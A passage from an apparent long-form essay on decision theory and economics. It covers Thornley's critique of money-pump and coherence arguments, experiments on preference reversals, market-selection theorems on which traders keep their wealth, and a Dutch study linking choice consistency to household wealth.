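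The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms with expected utility but does not involve losses. The Dutch book theorem does concern losses, but it restricts an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's arguments come closest to what the AI researchers wanted, but they are not theorems, and they depend on premises Thornley finds doubtful.

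Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still prefers neither, it has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the album for the egg, and then the egg back for the album and a dollar. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it might accept both and end up with the egg and a dollar less, but it doesn't have to. Thornley suggests that the agent adopt a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it will then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

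The policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it looks ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and that it prefers Y to Z. The policy rules out Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent would then prefer X to Z as well. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both remaining options were worse than X, and would have kept X.

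Gustafsson has a scheme that is harder to escape. The agent starts with the egg, and the trader makes up to four offers:

1. It can pay $1 to keep the egg and end the dealing.
2. If it refuses, it can pay $2 to do the same.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap the egg for the album.
4. If it refuses that too, it can swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending up with the album minus $1, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the album, so a careful agent would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it would have to choose between the egg minus $2 and the album, and might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 instead of $1, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers, so it pays the $1.

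Thornley's policy blocks this scheme as well. An agent that has turned down the album won't accept the album minus $1, so it can safely refuse every offer and keep the egg. Gustafsson had already argued against policies of this kind. Once the agent has passed up the album, that option is gone, and it is hard to see why it should affect a later choice between the egg and the album minus $1. If the agent has no preference between those two, taking either one can't be irrational.

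But Gustafsson's reply concerns what rationality requires, while the claim about AI was a prediction. An AI could follow Thornley's policy even if rationality didn't require it to, and it would have a good reason to, since the policy protects it from these schemes without making it worse off by its own preferences. Such an AI would be hard to exploit even though it didn't maximise expected utility.

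One critic replied to Thornley with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and nobody can money-pump it. If the agent would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, then it would not pay to move from Z back to X. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cyclic preferences, and expected utility theory requires more than that. The critic acknowledged that the theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move. But the critic thought Thornley was reading the AI researchers too literally, since any English summary of a theorem leaves out some assumptions, and that others had already made essentially the same objection.

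The two agreed on most of the mathematics. If completeness fails, so do Gustafsson's defences of transitivity and of the stronger forms of independence, because they rely on it. His arguments against circular preferences and against preferences like Ann's don't rely on completeness.

### Do markets exploit inconsistent people?

Only the dean can give the academic a contract. If several deans offered the same swaps, they would compete for her business and lower the charge.

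*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) models an economy in which competition protects consumers from money pumps. The consumers may have unusual preferences about when to consume, and any beliefs about how they will behave in future. A monopolist could exploit some of them, but in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves her with less than she started with.

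Market prices can protect people with circular preferences from losing money. Suppose a collector has such preferences over three paintings that sell for $100, $110 and $120. She swaps the cheapest for the most expensive and pays $20, swaps that for the middle one and receives $10, then swaps back to the cheapest and receives another $10. She ends up with her original painting and has lost nothing, because everyone buys and sells at the same prices.

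If each swap also cost her $1 in fees, she would be $3 poorer. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. A collector who knew she would make all three swaps might never make the first.

Laibson and Yariv also point out that the absence of Dutch books doesn't distinguish ordinary preferences from unusual ones. A person who has never been money-pumped may have consistent preferences, or she may shop in competitive markets. Competition offers only limited protection. Someone who resolves every January to start saving, and spends the money every December, may pay a fair price for everything she buys and still reach old age with no savings.

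Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, describe people whom a market does exploit. Before buying a lottery ticket, these people ask one previous buyer how it went, and they buy if the answer is good. Suppose a ticket pays $15 half the time and otherwise nothing. At a price of $10, half of the previous buyers made a profit, so half of the people who ask will buy, and they lose $2.50 on average. The seller can raise the price to $14 without losing any buyers, because half of the previous buyers still made a profit, and the average loss rises to $6.50.

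Rubinstein and Spiegler show that the same thing can happen through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Their buyers follow what they call a non-rational procedure, but the harm comes from a false belief about the lottery, which could be consistent with a buyer's other beliefs. A buyer who was certain that the ticket would pay $15 because one lucky friend said so would have coherent probabilities and would lose just as much.

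### The search for a real money pump

Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that inconsistency harms people in practice. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences, but no demonstration that anyone had been continually exploited because of circular choices.

They then turned to preference reversals, a kind of inconsistency that psychologists have studied since the 1970s. In the standard experiment, one bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The other has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer bet when they can have only one, but set a higher price on the riskier one.

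Suppose someone chooses the safer of two bets, but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. An experimenter can sell her the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3. These trades, which economists call arbitrage, leave her $2 poorer and with neither bet.

Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences paid for it. Participants in all four changed their behaviour once they had lost money:

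- Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found that arbitrage cut the average cost of a reversal by 39%, though reversals did not become less frequent.
- Chu and Chu (1990) counted 39 reversals before arbitrage and 5 after at most two transactions. In a group with no limit on transactions, the number fell from 55 to 1 after three.
- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) saw the rate of reversals fall from 33% by half after three rounds, and to below 5% after the ninth.
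- Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds.

The people in these experiments lost money at first, which is evidence that inconsistency can be costly when somebody is there to exploit it. The experiments are also evidence that such losses soon shrink, at least when they come quickly and have an obvious cause. A person who chooses a pension badly may not discover the mistake for thirty years, and cannot then go back and choose again.

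Without arbitrage, the results are more mixed. Cox and Grether (1996) found that reversals became much less common over five rounds of one kind of auction, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six rounds with real money. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common.

The rest of the search found little evidence of harm. Hundreds of studies have shown that people choose differently when the same facts are described as gains or as losses, but the only signs that this left anyone worse off came from a few classroom negotiations that counted towards business students' grades. Another kind of inconsistency occurs when adding a third option reverses someone's choice between two others, and none of 200 publications on it showed that it left people worse off.

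Arkes and colleagues also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples. They received ten suggestions and thought one of the new ones deserved a closer look. In that study, people divided their stakes as if two events together were more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. The bets were hypothetical, but Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found something similar with real payoffs in 1983. Anyone who bets on "rain and wind" when she could have bet on "rain" for the same prize makes a dominated choice, even if no trader is trying to exploit her.

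Arkes and colleagues give two possible reasons for the shortage of evidence. Researchers may have thought the harms too obvious to need testing, or they may have looked for harms, found none and been unable to publish. Those searching for money pumps also looked only for people who were exploited repeatedly, so someone who paid the dean a single dollar to hear no more offers would not have counted.

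### Useful rules that break the axioms

Arkes and colleagues go further and argue that good rules of behaviour can produce inconsistent choices. In one of their examples, taken from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest is offered a basket of fruit. If it holds one apple, he takes nothing, but if it holds two, he takes one. The extra apple reverses his choice between an apple and nothing, although he follows the same sensible rule both times, which is not to take the last one.

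Gustafsson's answer to examples like this is that we should describe outcomes in enough detail to include any difference a rational person may care about. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two is not, so the guest faces different outcomes and his choices fit one ranking. Sen would say that this supports his point, because we had to know about manners before we could tell whether the guest was consistent.

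A biological example is harder to redescribe. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) modelled an animal that must survive the winter by foraging in places that differ in the chances of finding food and meeting a predator. For a wide range of energy reserves, the choices that gave it the best prospects ran in a circle: B over A, C over B, and A over C. If the animal will face the same pair of places again tomorrow, one could count choosing A over B and choosing A over C as different options. But an observer who recorded only where the animal went would see a violation of transitivity, and an animal that avoided the circle would be more likely to die.

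Gigerenzer thinks the axioms can guide choices, if at all, only in what Savage called small worlds, where the agent knows everything that might happen and what would follow. Savage himself thought it ridiculous to apply his theory to a game of chess or a picnic. The money-pump argument is set in a small world, because Gustafsson requires the agent to know about every offer in advance. He has a good reason, since losing money to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. But the argument therefore fits the dean's office better than most places where people make or lose money.

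The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued more generally that inconsistent rules can be useful to people with limited time and attention. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, he considers someone choosing between three automatic cars.

| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest automatic car is consistent, but she would accept a much more dangerous car to save a dollar. A better rule is to choose the safer car unless the other is at least $1,000 cheaper. Suppose car A is safer than car B, car B is safer than car C, and each is less than $1,000 cheaper than the one before. A buyer who follows this rule chooses A over B and B over C. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she chooses C over A, and her preferences are circular, like the academic's.

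Thorstad's longer article, *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, gives a similar example about beliefs. Someone who wants to know which of two cities is larger could go by the most reliable clue on which they differ, such as whether each has an airport. She would probably be right more often if she kept checking clues until one city was two ahead. But if she compares three cities in pairs, this rule may lead her to judge Leeds bigger than Bristol, Bristol bigger than Cardiff, and yet Cardiff bigger than Leeds. At least one of these judgements must be false, though she may still make fewer mistakes than with the first rule.

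These examples don't show that good decisions have to be inconsistent. If the car buyer counted each star as worth $500, she would rank A first, C second and B last, with no circle, and she would never buy a very dangerous car to save a dollar. Thorstad claims that people who can't weigh everything this way often have to choose between simple rules that are consistent and better rules that are not. The better rule leaves the buyer open to a dealer who offers to swap her car three times for a small fee, but she is much more likely to have an accident than to meet such a dealer.

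## Market selection: which consistent traders keep their wealth

An inconsistent person may never meet a dealer who exploits her, but she probably uses markets every day. Many economists have argued that market competition gradually moves money from people who make bad decisions to people who make good ones. If they are right, wealth should end up with consistent agents even when nobody tries to exploit inconsistent ones.

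### Firms that survive

The argument began with firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) thought that competition keeps the firms that happen to make profits, whatever their reasons for acting as they do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving, although none of the travellers planned anything.

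In 1953, Friedman used this kind of reasoning to defend the assumption that firms maximise their expected returns. He compared firms to an expert billiard player, who doesn't calculate angles but plays as if he did, since otherwise he wouldn't be an expert. A firm whose habits or guesses keep it far from maximising returns will lose money until it needs outside help to survive. Friedman concluded that economists can treat the surviving firms as if they were maximisers.

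Alchian's own claim was weaker. To survive, a firm only has to make some profit and do better than its actual competitors, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners are slow. He also warned against mistaking luck for skill. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. A company that has lasted for a century may also have survived by luck, and we can't tell without knowing how many companies started.

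Even a firm that maximises profit may not survive. Suppose a firm has $3 million in cash. Each year it earns $1 million with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses $1 million, and it closes if the cash runs out. Its owner wants the highest expected value of dividends, and counts a dollar next year as worth 95 cents now. Her best policy is to keep $3 million in the firm and pay herself anything above that. Keeping a fourth million would make the firm safer, but not by enough to justify delaying her dividends. Since the firm never holds more than $3 million, three bad years in a row would close it, and this will eventually happen if it hasn't already closed. On average it lasts about 21 years. If she left all the earnings in the firm, it would have a 70% chance of never closing, but she would never receive a dividend.

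Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, prove a much more general version of this result. In their model, a firm that maximises expected discounted dividends is certain to fail eventually. Other firms, such as those that pay a steady dividend lower than their average earnings, have some chance of surviving for ever. These firms can also attract investors, as long as the going rate of return is below what the best firms could pay. If new firms are varied enough, practically all the firms still operating after a long time will not have maximised profit.

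But the owner of the failed firm isn't necessarily poor. When she had $3 million in the firm, her future dividends were worth about $3.7 million on average. So we can't reliably judge how much money an owner made by whether her firm survived.

Prices cause another problem for the argument. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) explain that a firm's profits depend on prices, which depend on how much capital each other firm has. As some firms grow and others shrink, their ranking by profit can change, and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

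### Patience and the ownership of capital

Households can lose their wealth without any bad luck. At 10% interest, a household with a discount factor of 0.95 grows richer each year and one with 0.90 grows poorer. But 10% can't last if patient households keep saving, because capital becomes more plentiful and the interest rate falls. It stops falling when the most patient households no longer want to add to their wealth, which happens when

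β(1 + r) = 1

For β = 0.95, this gives an interest rate of about 5.3%. The household with β = 0.90 then loses 5.3% of its wealth every year. If it starts with $100,000, it has about $450 left after a century.

The mathematician Frank Ramsey reached a similar conclusion at the end of *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He imagined families that live for ever and discount the future at different rates. In equilibrium, society divides into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level", where bliss is an income so high that more money would not make a family better off. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, later proved a version of this conjecture in which the most patient households end up owning all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

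A small difference in patience will eventually separate these households, even if their beliefs are identical. Real economies differ somewhat from this, partly because people die and new people arrive. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add newcomers who start with nothing and for whom nobody already present has saved. The most patient people may still own all the capital, but in some cases less patient people own some too. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

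### Traders who disagree

Traders in asset markets also differ in their beliefs. Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied such traders in 1992, assuming that they all save by the same rule. Under that assumption, traders who maximise expected log wealth, as Kelly's gambler does, end up with all the wealth. But if nobody does this, the wealth doesn't necessarily go to the traders with the most accurate beliefs.

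Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. He found that among traders with the same discount factor, those who make accurate predictions prosper and the others lose everything. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-efficient allocation, meaning one where no trader could get an outcome they prefer without another getting one they like less.

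To derive the main result, suppose a coin lands heads or tails each period. For every sequence of tosses, traders can buy a ticket that pays out if that sequence occurs, so the market is complete. The total amount available to consume each period stays between two fixed positive limits. Each trader maximises expected discounted utility, and her marginal utility u′(c), the value to her of a little more consumption, rises without limit as her consumption c approaches zero.

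Let P_A(h) be the probability that trader A gives to a sequence of tosses h, which is t tosses long. At the start, a little more consumption after h is worth β_A^t × P_A(h) × u_A′(c_A) to her. She buys tickets until this value is proportional to their price:

β_A^t × P_A(h) × u_A′(c_A) = k_A × price(h)

where k_A is a constant that depends on how rich she is. Trader B faces the same price. If we divide her equation by his, the price cancels:

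u_A′(c_A) / u_B′(c_B) = (k_A / k_B) × (β_B / β_A)^t × P_B(h) / P_A(h)

Suppose the right side grows without limit. B can't consume more than the total available, so his marginal utility can't fall below some positive number. A's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which means her consumption falls to zero.

To find out when this happens, take the logarithm of the right side and divide by t. The constants stop mattering as t grows. By the law of large numbers, the share of tosses that land heads approaches the true probability of heads, so the result approaches s_B − s_A, where each trader's *survival index* is

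s = ln β − I

and I measures how far that trader's beliefs are from the truth. If A's index is lower than B's, the ratio grows exponentially and A loses everything. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, use the same method to show that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market will vanish.

### Relative entropy

The quantity I is the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the trader's beliefs. If outcome s has true probability ρ(s) and the trader gives it probability π(s), then

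I = Σ ρ(s) × ln(ρ(s) / π(s))

It is zero if the beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. For a trader who gives heads a probability of 0.6 when the coin is fair,

I = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204

This is the average amount, on a log scale, by which the trader underestimates the probability of what happens. Over 100 tosses, half of them heads, the total is 2.04, which means the trader gave that sequence about an eighth of its true probability. He therefore bought too few of the tickets that paid out.

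The index is ln β − I, so we can also express a false belief as a loss of patience. The table does this for a fair coin.

| Trader's probability of heads | Relative entropy | Same effect as multiplying β by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 0.087 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.511 | 0.60 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 |

A trader who is certain of heads buys nothing that pays out after tails, and the first tail ruins him.

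### An accurate trader who loses everything

Suppose A knows that the coin is fair and has a discount factor of 0.96, while B believes that heads has probability 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.99. Their survival indices are

A: ln 0.96 − 0 = −0.041
B: ln 0.99 − 0.020 = −0.030

B has the higher index, so A's share of the wealth goes to zero, although her beliefs are right and his are wrong.

For example, suppose both traders have logarithmic utility, and A spends 4% of her wealth each period while B spends 1%. Each divides the rest between tickets on heads and tickets on tails, in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. When the coin lands tails, A's wealth rises by 21% relative to B's, because she put a larger share of her investment on tails. When it lands heads, her wealth falls by 19% relative to his. One head and one tail lower her wealth relative to his by about 2%. If the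 two start with equal wealth, their typical positions are as follows.

| Tosses | A's typical share of wealth | Chance that A is richer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 31% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 5% |

A wins money from B on average, but she spends it too fast to stay ahead. If she had B's discount factor, she would typically own 89% of the wealth after 100 tosses, and B's share would eventually shrink toward zero. B's false belief reduces his long-run share as much as lowering his discount factor from 0.99 to 0.97 would, so A would need a discount factor above 0.97 to outlast him. At A's actual discount factor, B would still outlast her if he believed that heads had a 62% chance, but not if he believed it had a 63% chance.

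Prices also end up wrong. Once B owns nearly everything, a ticket on heads costs about one and a half times as much as a ticket on tails, although both are equally likely to pay.

Both traders satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Like the impatient household, A preferred to spend her money early.

### Learning the odds

B never changes his mind, however many tails he sees. A trader who learns from experience does better, but he can still lose everything to somebody who knew the odds from the start.

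Suppose two traders have the same wealth, the same discount factor and logarithmic utility. One knows that the coin is fair. The other starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule after each toss. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, the learner has about an eighth of the other trader's wealth. After 10,000 tosses, he has about an eightieth. By then his estimate is very close to the truth, but he has not recovered his earlier losses and keeps losing a little more.

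*Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker 2016) gives a formula for cases like this. If two traders both allow for the truth, but one has d more unknown quantities to estimate, that trader will have fallen behind by a factor roughly proportional to t^(d/2) after t tosses. For example, one trader might assume that the tosses are independent, while another allows for the possibility that heads is more likely after heads. If the tosses really are independent, the second trader eventually loses everything, even though both learn the correct odds.

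The market as a whole can also appear to learn. Suppose two traders with logarithmic utility have equal wealth and the same discount factor. One believes the probability of heads is 50%, and the other believes it is 60%. The price of a ticket on heads reflects their average belief, 55%. If the coin lands heads, the second trader's share of the wealth rises to 54.5%, and his belief gets more weight in the next price. Blume and Easley point out that a Bayesian who began with equal confidence in the two probabilities would update in the same way, so her confidence in 60% would also rise to 54.5%.

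But the market can only select from the beliefs that traders hold. Suppose one trader puts the probability of an event at 40% and another at 59%. Their average, 49.5%, is very close to the truth, but the second trader is slightly more accurate, so he ends up with all the wealth and the price settles at 59%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* criticises the standard models because, in them, selecting the most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging opposite biases.

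If the beliefs are 40% and 60%, the two traders have equal indices and neither permanently holds most of the wealth. Each is sometimes very rich and sometimes nearly penniless, and the price keeps moving between their beliefs. With more traders and more than three possible outcomes each period, some traders' share of the wealth can shrink towards zero even if no one has a higher index, because at every moment some other trader is doing much better.

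### Attitudes to risk and growth

The survival index contains no term for risk aversion, because the traders in the derivation above bet against one another over a limited total. Risk aversion did affect wealth among the three investors betting on the 60% coin, who bet at fixed odds and could grow rich without limit. Dick, with logarithmic utility, almost certainly ended up richer than the more cautious Harriet, whose utility function was −1/w.

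If Dick and Harriet have the same discount factor and the same accurate beliefs, the ratio of their marginal utilities never changes. Dick's marginal utility is 1/c and Harriet's is 1/c², so his consumption is always proportional to the square of hers. Both can go on consuming for ever if the total is limited, but if the economy grows, his consumption grows faster than hers. If they each start by consuming one unit, Dick consumes 100 by the time Harriet consumes 10, and 10,000 by the time she consumes 100. She gets steadily richer, but her share of consumption falls from a half to 9% and then to 1%.

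Growth can therefore favour a less accurate trader. If total consumption grows by 2% a period, Dick could believe that a fair coin lands heads 59% of the time and still end up with nearly all the wealth, even if Harriet knows the coin is fair. In 2008 the economist Hongjun Yan found that survival in a growing economy depends on patience, accuracy and risk aversion together.

Yan also found that selection can be extremely slow. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once a year and two traders differ only in their beliefs about it. If one is accurate and the other gives heads a 60% chance, the mistaken trader's wealth typically halves relative to the accurate trader's every 34 years. If he gives heads a 55% chance, halving takes about 138 years. Selection would be much faster if the coin were tossed every day, because its speed depends on how often beliefs are tested. A mistake about the weather may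 become clear within a week, while a mistake about the average return on shares may not become clear in the trader's lifetime.

### When people can't bet on everything

Accurate traders profit from other people's mistakes by taking the other side of their bets, but they can't do this if the right tickets aren't for sale. Blume and Easley show that market selection can then fail, and accurate traders can lose everything to less accurate traders who are just as patient.

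Suppose farmers can save only by keeping sheep. Flocks grow by 21% in a wet year and shrink by 19% in a dry one, and wet and dry years are equally common. Two farmers have a discount factor of 0.95 and get utility √c from eating c sheep in a year. If R is the number of sheep that each sheep becomes by next year, the best plan is to keep a fraction of the flock equal to

(β × expected value of √R)²

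One farmer knows that half of all years are wet. She calculates an expected value of 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1, so each year she keeps 90.25% of her flock and eats the rest. The other thinks that 70% of years are wet. His expected value is 1.04, so he keeps 97.6%. They get the same weather, but after thirty years the accurate farmer has about a tenth as many sheep as the optimist.

The optimist wins because his mistake makes him save more. But if the farmers could trade promises of wet-year sheep for promises of dry-year sheep, he would give up too many of his dry-year sheep, and she would eventually own nearly everything. In Blume and Easley's version, optimists also push up the price of the asset, which gives accurate traders another reason to spend now instead of saving.

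With logarithmic utility, both farmers would keep 95% of their flocks whatever they believed about the weather, so optimism would bring no advantage. According to Blume and Easley, Sandroni noted that traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs do well even in incomplete markets.

False optimism can help a trader keep her wealth even when markets are complete. In 2020, Jaroslav Borovička studied traders with *recursive preferences*, which allow a person's attitude to risk to vary independently of her willingness to shift spending between years. In the standard theory, one utility curve determines both. He showed that a trader with false beliefs can then survive alongside an accurate one, or even take all the wealth. As with the sheep, beliefs affect how much each trader saves as well as which bets she makes.

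### Noise traders

Economists call people who trade on false beliefs or irrelevant information *noise traders*. Blume and Easley write that Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in 1990 that noise traders can earn higher expected returns than accurate traders by taking more risk. The following year, the four economists argued that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market.

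The 60% coin shows how overconfidence can make someone richer. Harriet knows the odds and stakes 10% of her wealth on each toss. Her twin has the same utility function but thinks heads has a 70% chance, so he stakes 21%, which is close to the Kelly stake of 20%. After a hundred tosses, Harriet typically has $455 and her twin has $746. His false belief makes him worse off by his own utility function, but it almost certainly makes him richer in the end.

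Blume and Easley don't think the 1991 result refutes Friedman's argument, because the result assumes that bets don't affect prices. The twin bets at even odds however much he stakes. In a real market, if people like him owned most of the wealth, their demand would raise the price of a bet on heads, and accurate traders could profit by selling it to them. Higher expected returns also don't show that a trader will keep his wealth, because he can have them and still be almost certain to go broke.

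Someone with no consistent plan could also overtake Harriet. Suppose a bettor stakes 19% of his money on some tosses and 21% on others, depending on which shirt he is wearing, although he doesn't care about shirts. No utility function over wealth explains why he treats identical bets differently, but his money grows almost as fast as possible. Blume and Easley also conclude, from their 1992 work on markets where traders set the prices, that some consistent investment rules lose everything to rules that no rational trader would choose.

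The theorem assumes that every trader maximises expected discounted utility, so the survival index only ranks consistent traders against one another and doesn't measure how inconsistent traders do. Among consistent traders, it ranks the patient and accurate higher, though the axioms require neither patience nor accuracy.

Noise traders can affect prices even when they have little money. Suppose a crash has a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and everyone has logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. A pessimist with 1% of the wealth thinks that the probability is 10%. The price of crash insurance reflects the average belief weighted by wealth:

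0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0011

This is eleven times the true probability. In this example, the pessimist's influence fades as he loses the rest of his money. But Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield showed in 2006 that in some markets, traders with false beliefs continue to affect prices even as their share of the wealth goes to zero.

### Do the losers agree to lose?

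A trader who loses his wealth in a complete market agreed to every trade that ruined him. Economists usually take this as a reason not to restrict his trading, since each trade made him better off by his own preferences when he planned it. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) object in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* that people may agree to a bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

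In one of their examples, two traders with logarithmic utility divide one unit of consumption. One thinks the first of two outcomes has a 60% chance, and the other thinks it has a 40% chance. In equilibrium, each gets 0.6 if the outcome she considers more likely occurs and 0.4 otherwise. Both prefer this bet to 0.5 for certain. But if the first outcome's true probability is anywhere between 45% and 55%, the bet gives both of them lower expected utility than 0.5 for certain would.

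Traders who lose their wealth in the long run have a similar complaint. Blume and colleagues prove that if traders have the same discount factor, an allocation in which someone's consumption falls towards zero can't be efficient when judged by the true probabilities. If the traders had known those probabilities, they could have found an arrangement they all preferred. A has no such complaint, because she ran out of money through impatience and got what she wanted.

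Blume and colleagues therefore consider limits on borrowing and fees that discourage trade. These measures might protect people from betting their wealth away, but would also prevent some useful insurance. Whether they help depends on the true probabilities, which regulators usually don't know any better than traders do.

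## Do consistent people earn or own more? The evidence

Theories of market selection leave open whether consistent people end up richer than inconsistent ones, and the results of two studies that compared them seem to conflict. In the Netherlands, people who made more consistent choices in an experiment also tended to own more, whereas in a Canadian experiment, people who made inconsistent choices earned more from those choices. The studies tested consistency in different ways, and the Dutch study measured wealth while the Canadian one measured earnings from the experiment.

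### Testing consistency with two shopping trips

Suppose a shopper spends $20 a week on apples and pears, and prices change between her two trips.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys for $20 | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 8 apples, 4 pears | $19 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 6 apples, 7 pears | $16 |

In week 1, she could have bought the week 2 basket and had a dollar left for another pear. If she prefers more fruit to less, her choice shows that she ranks the week 1 basket above the week 2 basket. In week 2, she could have bought the week 1 basket with $4 to spare, so this choice shows the opposite. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both choices.

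Her purchases violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. The axiom also covers longer chains. If she buys A when she could have afforded B, and B when she could have afforded C, she must not buy C when A costs less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the purchases maximise some utility function that increases with the amounts bought.

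A shopper either satisfies GARP or violates it, so the axiom alone doesn't distinguish one small slip from constant confusion. In 1972 Afriat proposed a score from 0 to 1, now called the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To calculate it, we pretend the shopper had only a fraction of her money each week, and find the largest fraction at which her choices stop contradicting each other. The week 2 basket would have cost 95% of her week 1 budget. With slightly less than that, she couldn't have afforded it, so her week 1 choice would no longer show that she ranked the week 2 basket lower. Her CCEI is therefore 0.95. Roughly speaking, she wasted up to 5% of her budget by her own ranking.

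### Dutch households

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (*Who Is (More) Rational?*, 2014) gave a similar test to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices about how to divide points between a blue account and a red account. At the end, the computer randomly picked one round and one of the two accounts, and the participant received 25 cents for each point in that account.

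In every round, a line on the screen showed the available divisions. On one sample line from the instructions, a participant could choose 20 blue points and 41 red, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. Each red point she gave up gained her about one and a half blue points. This rate changed from round to round, like the prices of apples and pears.

A very cautious participant could put the same number of points in each account to be certain of her payment. A participant who cared only about her expected payment would put everything in the cheaper account. Both would satisfy GARP, and so would people with many attitudes to risk in between.

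The average CCEI was 0.881, which means that budgets would have to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. As a benchmark, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659. Of the real participants, 22.8% had no violations. People with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher on average than people with low incomes, and the youngest group scored 5.1 points higher than the oldest.

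Choi and colleagues then compared these scores with each household's net worth, excluding pensions, averaged over 2008 and 2009. They used the score of the person most involved in the household's finances. In the 2013 working paper's main sample of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth. The published article gives a range of 15–19%. For a household with the median wealth of about €93,000, 18% is about €17,000.

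These figures adjust for household income, the number of children, and the test-taker's age, sex, education, occupation and whether they had a partner. The estimate is still imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 33%.

The result also depends somewhat on which households the analysis includes. The main sample leaves out people under 35, who often have good reasons to borrow. When Choi and colleagues put them back, the difference fell to 15%. Because the main analysis uses the logarithm of wealth, it also leaves out 74 households whose debts exceeded their assets. This omission matters because people who make poor financial decisions may well end up in debt. In an analysis in euros, which can include these households, higher scores were again associated with more wealth, by roughly €13,000 per standard deviation, but the result just missed the usual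 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

### Could something else explain the Dutch result?

People with high scores may have had higher incomes in the past, or different attitudes to risk. Choi and colleagues couldn't measure all such differences, so they added whatever related measures they had and checked whether the estimate changed. If an unmeasured difference in preferences explained the result, a rough measure of preferences should explain at least part of it.

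Most of these changes made little difference. For 449 households, Choi and colleagues also had income data for 2004 and 2006, and adjusting for it reduced the estimate by only 2%. Adding measures of risk tolerance, conscientiousness and expected lifespan left the main estimate nearly unchanged, and removing the adjustment for education raised it by about 7%.

This check is only as good as the extra measures. The most worrying omission is patience, which can make one consistent household several times richer than another. Choi and colleagues did not measure it directly and relied mainly on conscientiousness, which they assessed using statements such as "I do chores right away". If patient people also took more care over the 25 choices, patience could explain much of their wealth and some of their consistency.

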